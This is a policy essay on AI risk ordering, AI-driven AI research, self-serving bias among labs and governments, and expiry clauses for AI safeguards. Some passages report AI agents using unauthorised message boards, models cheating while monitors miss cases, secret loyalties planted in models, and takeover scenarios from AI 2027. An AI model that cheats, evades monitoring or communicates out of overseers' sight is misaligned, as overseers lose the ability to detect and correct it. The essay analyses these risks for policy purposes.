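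**Computing power.** By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had done less work than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI's November report put the figure at $2,400, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Few universities could pay such bills, and OpenAI presumably gets the same work more cheaply because it runs its own models. Mink suggests in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large budgets could produce a growing lead. However, these figures describe one company's use of AI, not its share of the world's computing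 power, which would be a better measure of concentration.

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Comparisons between open and closed models usually leave out internal models. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and open-weight models are six months behind the public one, people who depend on open weights are nine months behind the company. Precautions against misuse can widen this gap. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. If a finding like that delays a release, the developer has the model to itself for longer.

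**AI's share of AI research.** OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September. They also set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

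Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in late November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be true if AI saves researchers a lot of work but something else, such as computing power, limits how fast the models improve.

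By these measures, AI does a large and growing share of AI research but not yet most of it. So far, little evidence points to a self-reinforcing lead. Open-weight models are catching up with the leading models, which is evidence against one, although a growing gap between internal and public models could hide the effect.

Power can concentrate without a runaway lead, though. In June 2026, one official was deciding who could use Mythos 5, even though AI ran very little of the US government. The danger of officials or executives controlling access to AI can therefore arise before the last stage, while a coup that replaces soldiers and officials with AI probably can't happen until then.

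OpenAI's experience also shows why safeguards for the research stage need to be broad. In the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent, but researchers shifted about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to other models. Restricting one model may make that model safer without slowing research much.

### What scenarios assume about the order

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, misalignment and power concentration both become critical when AI takes over AI research. A company automates coding and then AI research within a single year. When staff find evidence that the newest system is misaligned, a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and their decision determines which of the two risks happens. In one ending they keep using it, and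 AI later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other they slow down and fix the problem, and the committee is left in control of the most powerful AI in the world.

By late 2025 Kokotajlo thought progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is also later than the equivalent step in the scenario. These later dates affect when the risks arrive but not their order.

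The time between stages matters more for policy than the starting date. In *AI 2027*, AI is advising the government within months of automating research. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a company's executives become dominant about six years after the company automates research. With six years, a government could wait for research automation and still have time to pass laws about AI in the army, but with only a few months, it would have to pass them beforehand. Both scenarios are stories, and neither is evidence about which interval is more likely.

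### What incident counts leave out

A government that set its priorities by counting incidents would probably put misalignment first in 2026 and power concentration last. But a count depends on how many incidents people find and report as well as how many happen. AISI treats its figures for cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. The Hugging Face investigation covered a single week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed.

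Suppose monitors catch 40 of 100 incidents one year. If incidents double the next year but monitors catch only a fifth of them, the count is still 40. The weakening that Taylor and colleagues found could have this effect, so a steady or falling count would not show that agents had become safer. Conversely, if companies logged incidents systematically, as METR wants, the count would rise even if agents behaved no worse.

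The problem is greatest for power concentration. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model is trying to prevent any record of an incident, and the plan may produce nothing visible until it succeeds. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low. The same is true of a group quietly preparing a biological attack.

### Why later risks may need earlier work

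Even if the risks did arrive one at a time, governments should not always deal with them in that order. Work on a safeguard has to start early enough to finish before the risk arrives. If agents that could cause a very large accident are two years away and better monitoring takes one year to build, work on monitoring has to start within a year. Suppose AI that could carry out a coup is six years away, but it takes five years to pass laws on military AI, write them into contracts and give courts and legislatures the means to check compliance. That work also has to start within a year. If automated research brought the coup risk forward by two years, the legal work should have started a year ago.

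Safeguards designed early may not suit the systems that are eventually built. Technical details, such as how to test a model for hidden loyalties, will probably be easier to settle once those systems exist. But legislators can decide now who may change a military AI's instructions and which outsiders may inspect it, and they are more likely to agree before anybody knows who would gain from having no such rules.

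Misuse matters no less as the other risks arrive, because AI that can do research or act alone is also more useful to an attacker. But the benefit of adding safeguards changes. Once an open-weight model has a capability, spending money to keep other models closed does little to stop attackers from using that capability, and the same money would do more if it went to defences.

A government could prepare for this by choosing in advance which measurements will change its priorities. For example, it could require companies to give outside auditors access to their internal models once agents complete half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent is already close to that threshold. The rule would need figures that outsiders could check and compare, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track AI's progress in improving itself.

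## Self-serving judgment by AI companies and governments

Much of the evidence about AI risks comes from organisations that also create those risks. OpenAI measures how much of its own research is done by AI, and a government that wants to merge AI developers has to estimate how likely its own officials are to abuse their control of the merged developer. These organisations benefit from reassuring answers, and even people who try to be honest may lean towards the answer that suits them.

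### Why a well-meaning developer might race

Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, describes how good intentions could lead a developer to race. The developer worries mainly about what other people would do with AI, and thinks it is more ethical than its rivals. It then has three reasons to hurry:

- Whoever controls AGI may have unprecedented power over everyone else, so the developer wants to build it before someone worse does.
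- Weaker systems may soon let many people make bioweapons, so the world needs a "defensive AGI" that can stop them through deterrence and surveillance.
- Users keep finding ways around safeguards, so the developer should reach AGI quickly while releasing as little as possible.

Campos does not recommend this plan, and points out that rushing makes accidents more likely. Limits on access can reduce misuse but can't prevent an accident. The plan would also concentrate power by leaving one company with a system strong enough to police the world. Campos counts the danger of concentrated power as a kind of misuse, but a developer that trusts itself will see that danger only in its rivals.

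One commenter doubted that calling the race suicidal would persuade such a developer. The developer might conclude that going faster adds only 0.03 percentage points to the risk of doom for each percentage point it adds to its own share of the future. Assuming doom would destroy all of the future's value, racing is then worthwhile if the future would be more than 3 per cent better under the developer's control than under a rival's. A developer that estimates the difference at 10 per cent would conclude that it should race, but if the real difference is 2 per cent, racing does more harm than good.

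If two rivals with the same values both race because each believes it is the better choice, at least one has misjudged itself. If they speed up equally, neither gains any share and both add risk. The commenter preferred to tell governments and the public that a 10 per cent risk of AI takeover is unacceptable, an argument that doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of its own character.

### Experiments on self-serving bias

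The best-known experiments on self-serving judgment use a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first, from 1993, in which researchers gave 160 students the same case file and randomly assigned them to play either the injured motorcyclist or the driver. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted that a judge would award $14,527 more than the others did, and thought a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large compared with the judge's award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

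Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students. Half the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. Stark and Milyavsky later gave a similar instruction to half of 468 law students, who acted as lawyers in a version of the case with all the sums raised by 50%.

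| Result | No list | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues: gap in predicted award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Babcock and colleagues: pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Stark and Milyavsky: gap in predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Stark and Milyavsky: gap in fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

(A positive gap means that the motorcyclist's side gave the higher figure.)

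Listing weaknesses brought the predictions together, although the law students' gap was only marginally significant to begin with. Listing them hardly changed what the students considered fair. In AI policy, estimating the chance that a model will deceive its developers is a prediction, but deciding who should control the model is closer to a judgment about fairness. A developer that listed the weaknesses in its own case might therefore improve its estimate of the chance of deception and remain just as sure that it deserved control.

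Warnings about the bias work less well than lists. Babcock and colleagues report that telling disputants about it had no effect, because disputants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann had 391 law students argue or judge a mock Supreme Court case. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference.

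These results also give some reason to doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest is enough. Knowing about the bias did not help the disputants, so an executive who declares a financial stake may be no less biased for having done so. Disclosure may still help audiences discount what a company tells them, but these experiments did not test that.

### From students to companies and states

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an influential 1995 experiment that varied when people learned their roles. As in the original, pairs settled less often if they learned their roles before reading the file rather than afterwards. However, the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. Self-serving bias has appeared in enough other studies that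 it is probably real, but the early experiments may exaggerate it.

Experience does not seem to correct self-serving judgment. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants had turned down an offer better than the result they got in court. The defendants' errors cost $1.14 million on average, against $43,100 for the plaintiffs'. More experienced lawyers did no better. These figures overstate how often lawyers misjudge, because they leave out every case that settled and count reasonable gambles that lost.

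In another study, practising lawyers favoured their own side when predicting the results of real cases, and asking them to consider the weaknesses in their case did not reduce this bias. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case may resist such exercises. Spamann cautions that real lawyers choose whom to work for, so some may have believed in their side from the start. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence of the same bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

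AI executives have more reason to be biased than the students did, because they spend years in their role and many own shares. Nobody can check predictions about AI takeover against a series of past outcomes, as lawyers can check theirs against verdicts. But AI companies also have internal critics and competitors eager to point out their mistakes. None of these experiments tested executives, ministers or decisions about catastrophes. They justify expecting some bias, but they don't show how much to subtract from a company's estimate.

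### What OpenAI's founders wrote about control

A person who makes a claim that suits them may be doing so for at least three reasons. They may gain from making it (interest), their position may have changed what they believe (bias), or they may hold a view that they would hold in any position (sincere disagreement). The experimenters could detect bias because they gave people the same evidence and different roles. Nobody can do that with an AI company, so its documents reveal interests much more easily than biases.

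In a May 2015 email included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is close to the first step of the racing argument. By the end of that year, the two men had helped found OpenAI.

Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that its founders were negotiating over a for-profit company by September 2017. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but thought it equally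 unwise to give Musk the option of becoming a dictator. They also asked whether AGI was truly Sam Altman's main motivation. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after their reply.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions, and had not pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. This is the clearest admission in these documents, and it is direct evidence that self-interest affected what they did. They also wrote that they had avoided thinking seriously about success because it seemed "hubristic", which is neglect rather than bias. Neither admission shows that their position led them to underestimate the danger.

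OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. At the 2026 trial, Altman told the jury that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said the founders had believed that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises to him.

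### Anthropic and governments on their own power

Some companies acknowledge the danger they pose. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that AI companies could use their products to brainwash users, and wrote that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, under which they should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the models on it and can revise it, so the safeguard depends on the company it is supposed to restrain.

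In November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that a sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against handing over control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

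Everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market six days earlier, as a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows, and Altman and Wang run competing AI businesses. They may also sincerely disagree. The view that people should eventually let AI govern is unpopular and embarrasses the company, so commercial interest doesn't explain well why an employee would hold it. The dispute provides no evidence of bias on either side.

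Some insiders describe the danger more bluntly than their employers do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Working there had evidently not led him to play down the risk of misalignment. If his colleagues share his estimate, any bias they have is more likely to affect how much safer they think the world is with Anthropic in the race.

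Governments also tend to see danger in other people's control of AI. Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press describes the Trump administration as keen to win the race with China. When the administration imposed controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated access by foreigners as the danger, not its own power to grant exceptions. A government may have good evidence that a rival would use AI more harmfully than it would. But if it fears concentrated power in general, it should also accept limits on its own power, for example by letting a court review who gets access.

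### What critics and competitors gain

People who warn about concentrated power can benefit from the warning too. In July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta would gain customers from wide access. A day earlier, Amodei had called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers, whose open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. He did not support a ban on those models, though a ban might have helped Anthropic more.

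In court, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose while he ran a competitor, xAI. His lawyers quoted Brockman's private notes to suggest that the founders had secretly planned a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds with longer extracts and argues that Musk was trying to slow OpenAI down. Altman's testimony about Musk's wish for control was also convenient for OpenAI, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes as worth $852 billion and heading for a stock market listing.

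Campaigners have less money at stake, but their donations and influence may depend on the danger seeming serious. Researchers who specialise in a risk are in a similar position. Statements are more convincing when they go against the speaker's own interests. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development, although a slowdown could reduce the value of their own shares. This evidence is imperfect, because a slowdown might also protect the leading companies from competitors.

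The experiments give no reason to discount what companies say and trust their critics, because, as Spamann points out, a gap between two sides proves only that at least one of them is wrong. Having an interest also doesn't make an argument false. Zuckerberg's case for wide access would be just as strong if a charity had made it. The speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take a claim on trust, as when a company describes tests of a model that nobody else can examine.

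### Possible remedies

An auditor whom an AI company chooses and pays may share the company's bias, so a regulator should assign the auditor instead. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or a student. Though told to be fair and objective, they still favoured the side they were working for. Paying for accuracy may not help either, since an offer of €100 for a correct prediction did not reduce the bias in Engel and Glockner's own study. By contrast, the students who acted as justices in Spamann's experiment made predictions between those of the two sides.

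**Imagining a rival with the same power.** A company can ask whether it would accept its own plan if a competitor were in charge. Sutskever and Brockman did this when they compared Musk with Hassabis, and Karnofsky's veil of ignorance is a similar exercise for donors. The nearest evidence is the work on listing weaknesses. Doing so improved students' predictions but did not change their views of fairness, and it did not help practising lawyers. The question may be more useful to outsiders, because a company that would not trust a rival has to explain why it is different. Outsiders can check whether its board has the power to remove its chief executive, but not whether it has better intentions.

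**Commitments made in advance.** The experiments on timing suggest that people should agree on rules before they know who will benefit. Keeping those rules is harder. In 2015 Altman planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that could endanger humanity. In 2023 the board fired Altman, but he was back within days and most of its members were replaced. He later said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", California Insider reports. Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause because it wanted to stay competitive with other companies, according to Axios (2026). Outsiders can learn what a company currently intends from a commitment it can rewrite, but a contract or law that somebody else can enforce restrains the company more.

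**Independent oversight.** An agency that wants to use a powerful model, or to win a race with it, should not decide who may use it. Moving people between jobs may not be enough, because Spamann cites evidence that people remain biased by a role after they give it up. Someone who has just left an AI company may still share the company's view of its risks. A national regulator can be independent of the companies and still want its country to beat its rivals. Foreign inspectors would not share that aim, but few governments would let them examine military AI.

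Where no neutral judge is available, decision-makers can work out how biased they would have to be to make the wrong choice. In the three-policy loss table, a central AI project is the best choice if the chance that power-holders abuse control is below one in three. If the officials who would run the project put that chance at 5 per cent, they would still be right to choose it if the true figure were six times as high. If they put it at 25 per cent and the true figure is 40, they will choose the project, with an expected loss of 48, when licensing has an expected loss of 43.5. Officials whose estimate is that close to one in three should get another from someone with nothing to gain before they decide.

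## Expiry dates and reversible safeguards

Officials who underestimate how likely they are to abuse a power will do less damage if the power expires. A sunset clause, which sets a date for a law to expire, is a way to act against one risk without permanently deciding how to handle the others. Staged access, renewal by a second body and triggers tied to AI's capabilities have the same purpose. All of these work only if someone can actually stop the measure and if stopping it reverses most of its effects.

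### Who can undo what

| Device | Who can reverse it | How fast | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by not renewing the law | On the expiry date, or later if existing orders run on | Information and advantages gained before then |
| Renewal by a second body | That body, by refusing | At the end of each term | The same as for a sunset clause |
| Staged access to a hosted model | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Hours or days | What users have learned or copied |
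| Capability trigger | Whoever sets the threshold or runs the tests | When new results arrive | Capabilities that spread before anyone measured them |
| Published weights | Nobody | Never | The model itself |

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But cutting off a user doesn't remove what the user has already learned from the model, such as how to grow a virus. The ability to withdraw a model also gives whoever controls it power over customers who depend on the model, as Mythos 5's customers discovered.

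Under staged access, a developer offers a model to larger and larger groups and goes back a step if something goes wrong. The developer can reverse any step while it hosts the model, but it can't take back published weights, so publishing them has to come last. The first groups gain a head start over everyone else, which is a minor problem if each stage has a deadline but a serious one if the first stage can go on indefinitely.

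With a trigger, legislators don't have to predict when a capability will arrive. California's SB 53, for example, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That number is hard to dispute, but it measures the size of a training run rather than how dangerous the model is. Tests of what a model can do measure danger more directly, but the people who run them can influence the result. A trigger should also be able to loosen a restriction. For instance, a limit on a hosted model's hacking skills could end once open-weight models had the same skills.

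### What happened to laws with expiry dates

| Law | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sections of the USA PATRIOT Act | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 surveillance | End of 2012 | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and it lapsed in June 2026 |
| US assault weapons ban | September 2004 | It lapsed, and Congress has not restored it |
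| French state of emergency | 12 days after it began in November 2015 | Parliament extended it until 2017 and later made some of its powers permanent |

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show what share of temporary laws become permanent.

Weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The act's first major renewal made seven-eighths of its expiring sections permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Of the two exceptions, one let investigators demand almost any kind of record, and the other let them follow a suspect from one phone to another. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of these two powers and of a third, from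 2004, for watching "lone wolf" terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. One extension lasted only about a month. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never used the lone-wolf power, but Congress kept renewing it for another decade. All three powers lapsed in March 2020 but still apply to investigations that began before then.

Section 702 lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. The programme grew out of a law that Congress passed in 2007 to last 180 days. That law expired in February 2008, and Congress replaced it five months later with Section 702. Every renewal has set a new expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA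 Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains.

When Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the immediate obstacle to extending it was Democrats' opposition since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continued because a court had approved the programme for a year in March, and the law lets such approvals remain valid until they expire. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation that they last until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It had about 350,000 targets in 2025. In mid-November Congress was still deciding whether to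 restore the programme through its annual defence bill.

The assault weapons ban restricted the public rather than the government. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for ten years. In March 2004 a majority of senators voted, 52 to 47, to attach a renewal to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits, but the Senate then rejected the whole bill, and the ban lapsed that September. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, expected a renewal to have a small effect on gun violence at best. The ban had always exempted weapons that people already owned. A limit on open weights would have a similar gap, since it could not reach models that people had already downloaded.

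### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are the closest precedent for a government that takes control of AI during a crisis and promises to give it back. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* covers 40 constitutions, of which 38 contain rules for emergencies and 25 provide for restrictions on fundamental rights. Researchers know much less about how well such rules work.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 of them, or about 13 per cent, to be unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps only because a stricter rule gives a government more ways to break it. Still, a second chamber's formal veto may not restrain a government willing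 to ignore it.

In France, the second body, Parliament, did vote, and it kept agreeing. The government declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and Parliament's extensions kept it in force for about two years. During that time, according to Temple University, new anti-terror laws also expanded the powers of the police and intelligence agencies. A law of October 2017 made several emergency powers part of ordinary policing until the end of 2020, and Parliament made them permanent in 2021, four years after the emergency had formally ended.

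Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents extended it every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019.

### What renewal debates changed

Expiry dates rarely ended these surveillance powers, but they gave critics a regular chance to change them. In 2006 Congress required officials to give facts showing why the records they wanted were relevant to an investigation. In 2013 journalists used leaked documents to reveal that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The controversy delayed the next renewal, and the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress restored them with new limits. The deadline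 forced Congress to vote, but most legislators would not have known what to object to without the leak.

Renewals can also widen a power. *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (CyberScoop, 2026) counts 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024. Some were new restrictions, such as annual training for FBI staff who search the data and a complete ban on collecting messages that only mention a target. Others let agencies collect information on drug trafficking and demand help from more kinds of companies.

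A new restriction may also change nothing. From 2018 the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' messages in a small class of criminal cases. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI never complied in the six years the rule was in force. FBI searches for Americans' data did fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. But the 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into law, so the renewal probably explains only part of the drop.

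Legislators can't learn any of this from the expiry date alone. The Global Democracy Coalition's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* treats reviews of emergency laws as central to whether sunset clauses work. For AI, reviewers would need to see how officials had used their power, including which companies they had favoured, in time to influence the vote.

### Powers that never expire and safeguards that expire too soon

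An expiry date can fail because the people who hold a power also control its renewal, as with the Iran emergency. Even when a legislature votes on renewal, it may depend on the power's holders for information. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and in November three senior officials warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk. Most legislators can't check such claims. They would be in an even weaker position if the AI systems advising them belonged to the project whose powers they were reviewing.

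Officials may also look for a way around the expiry. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew after the first extension. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. A government with a large majority could still win every vote, so it also matters that courts can strike down an emergency and that reviewers have their own access to the evidence.

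The opposite failure is a safeguard that lapses while people still need it. The assault weapons ban lapsed after its renewal failed along with an unrelated bill, and a dispute over an appointment stopped the renewal of Section 702, which its supporters regard as a safeguard against attack. If a legislature fails to act at one deadline in ten, for reasons unrelated to the law in question, a safeguard that needs a new vote every two years has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five deadlines (0.9⁵), even if nearly everyone supports it. If the law instead required a vote to end the safeguard, the same failure to act would keep it in force.

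This suggests putting expiry dates on powers but not on checks. An official's power to decide who may use a model could lapse after two years unless the legislature renewed it. Auditors' right to inspect that model, and the official's duty to publish each decision, could stay in force until the legislature repealed them. If the power lapsed, the public would lose the restriction on access but could still see what companies and officials were doing.

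Some powers, such as the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, are also safeguards. For these, a legislature can let existing orders continue for a fixed time after the law expires, as Section 702's court approvals have. States Newsroom (2026) quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who calls this a "safety net" that Congress created for such a lapse. It prevents a sudden gap but also removes some of the pressure to decide. It can also leave practical questions open. Defense One (2026) reported doubts about whether agencies could add new targets under the old approvals and whether companies would keep cooperating.

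### Expiry and review terms in AI measures

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no expiry date, but companies must review their frameworks every year, and from 2027 a state department must advise each year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had no expiry date either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes both as part of a shift towards transparency in state bills. A permanent duty to publish is not very worrying, because it gives officials little control over who can use AI.

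The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission the power, for five years at a time, to revise parts of the law, including the threshold for the most capable models. This power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and either can revoke it sooner. Gridlock therefore preserves the Commission's power, whereas it ended Section 702.

The AI proposal with the clearest time limit would have suspended safeguards. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a Senate committee tried to save by tying it to broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have expired in about 2035. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, AI executives could dictate terms to other countries by then, so a ten-year term is close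 to permanent if AI progresses anything like that fast.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte (2026) announced in July, would set up federal oversight of advanced AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill as introduced would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The government could have lifted a suspension in a day, but states would have needed another act of Congress to restore their own rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought an earlier draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

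Transformer reported that, by December, neither a revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. Most measures in one rival, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, so a model that was dangerous when the law passed might have a downloadable equivalent before they took effect.

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. Some developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access, and an executive order in June formalised government review of models before release, as EY explains. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework is confidential,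 outsiders can't check whether the government's priority access has an end date or who could extend it.

Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Reuters, the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards are due a month later. Both are start dates rather than renewal dates. The accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. This makes it easy to reverse, because the companies it is supposed to restrain could abandon it without breaking the law.

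### A test of reversibility

Five questions help show whether a government could really undo a proposed safeguard. The answers below cover a licensing regime, in which developers need permission to release powerful models, and a single national project that absorbs the leading developers.

| Question | Licensing regime | Single national project |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | The legislature, or a court in a particular case | The government that runs it, or the legislature |
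| What happens if nobody acts? | It continues, or lapses if the law has an expiry date | It continues, unless its funding runs out |
| How long does ending it take? | Days for one decision, months for the whole law | Perhaps months by law, but years to rebuild competitors |
| What remains afterwards? | The lead that licensed companies gained | Models, chips and experts in one organisation |
| Can outsiders tell when to end it? | Yes, if the agency publishes its decisions | Hardly, if the work is secret |

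Licensing does fairly well if several companies hold licences and a court can review refusals, but it is vulnerable to a lapse in the law. When the PATRIOT Act powers expired for a day in 2015, Congress could restore them with little lost. If a licensing law lapsed for a day, a developer could publish a model's weights, and restoring the law would not bring them back. A licensing law with an expiry date therefore needs a run-off period, during which existing refusals stay in force and developers may not publish new weights.

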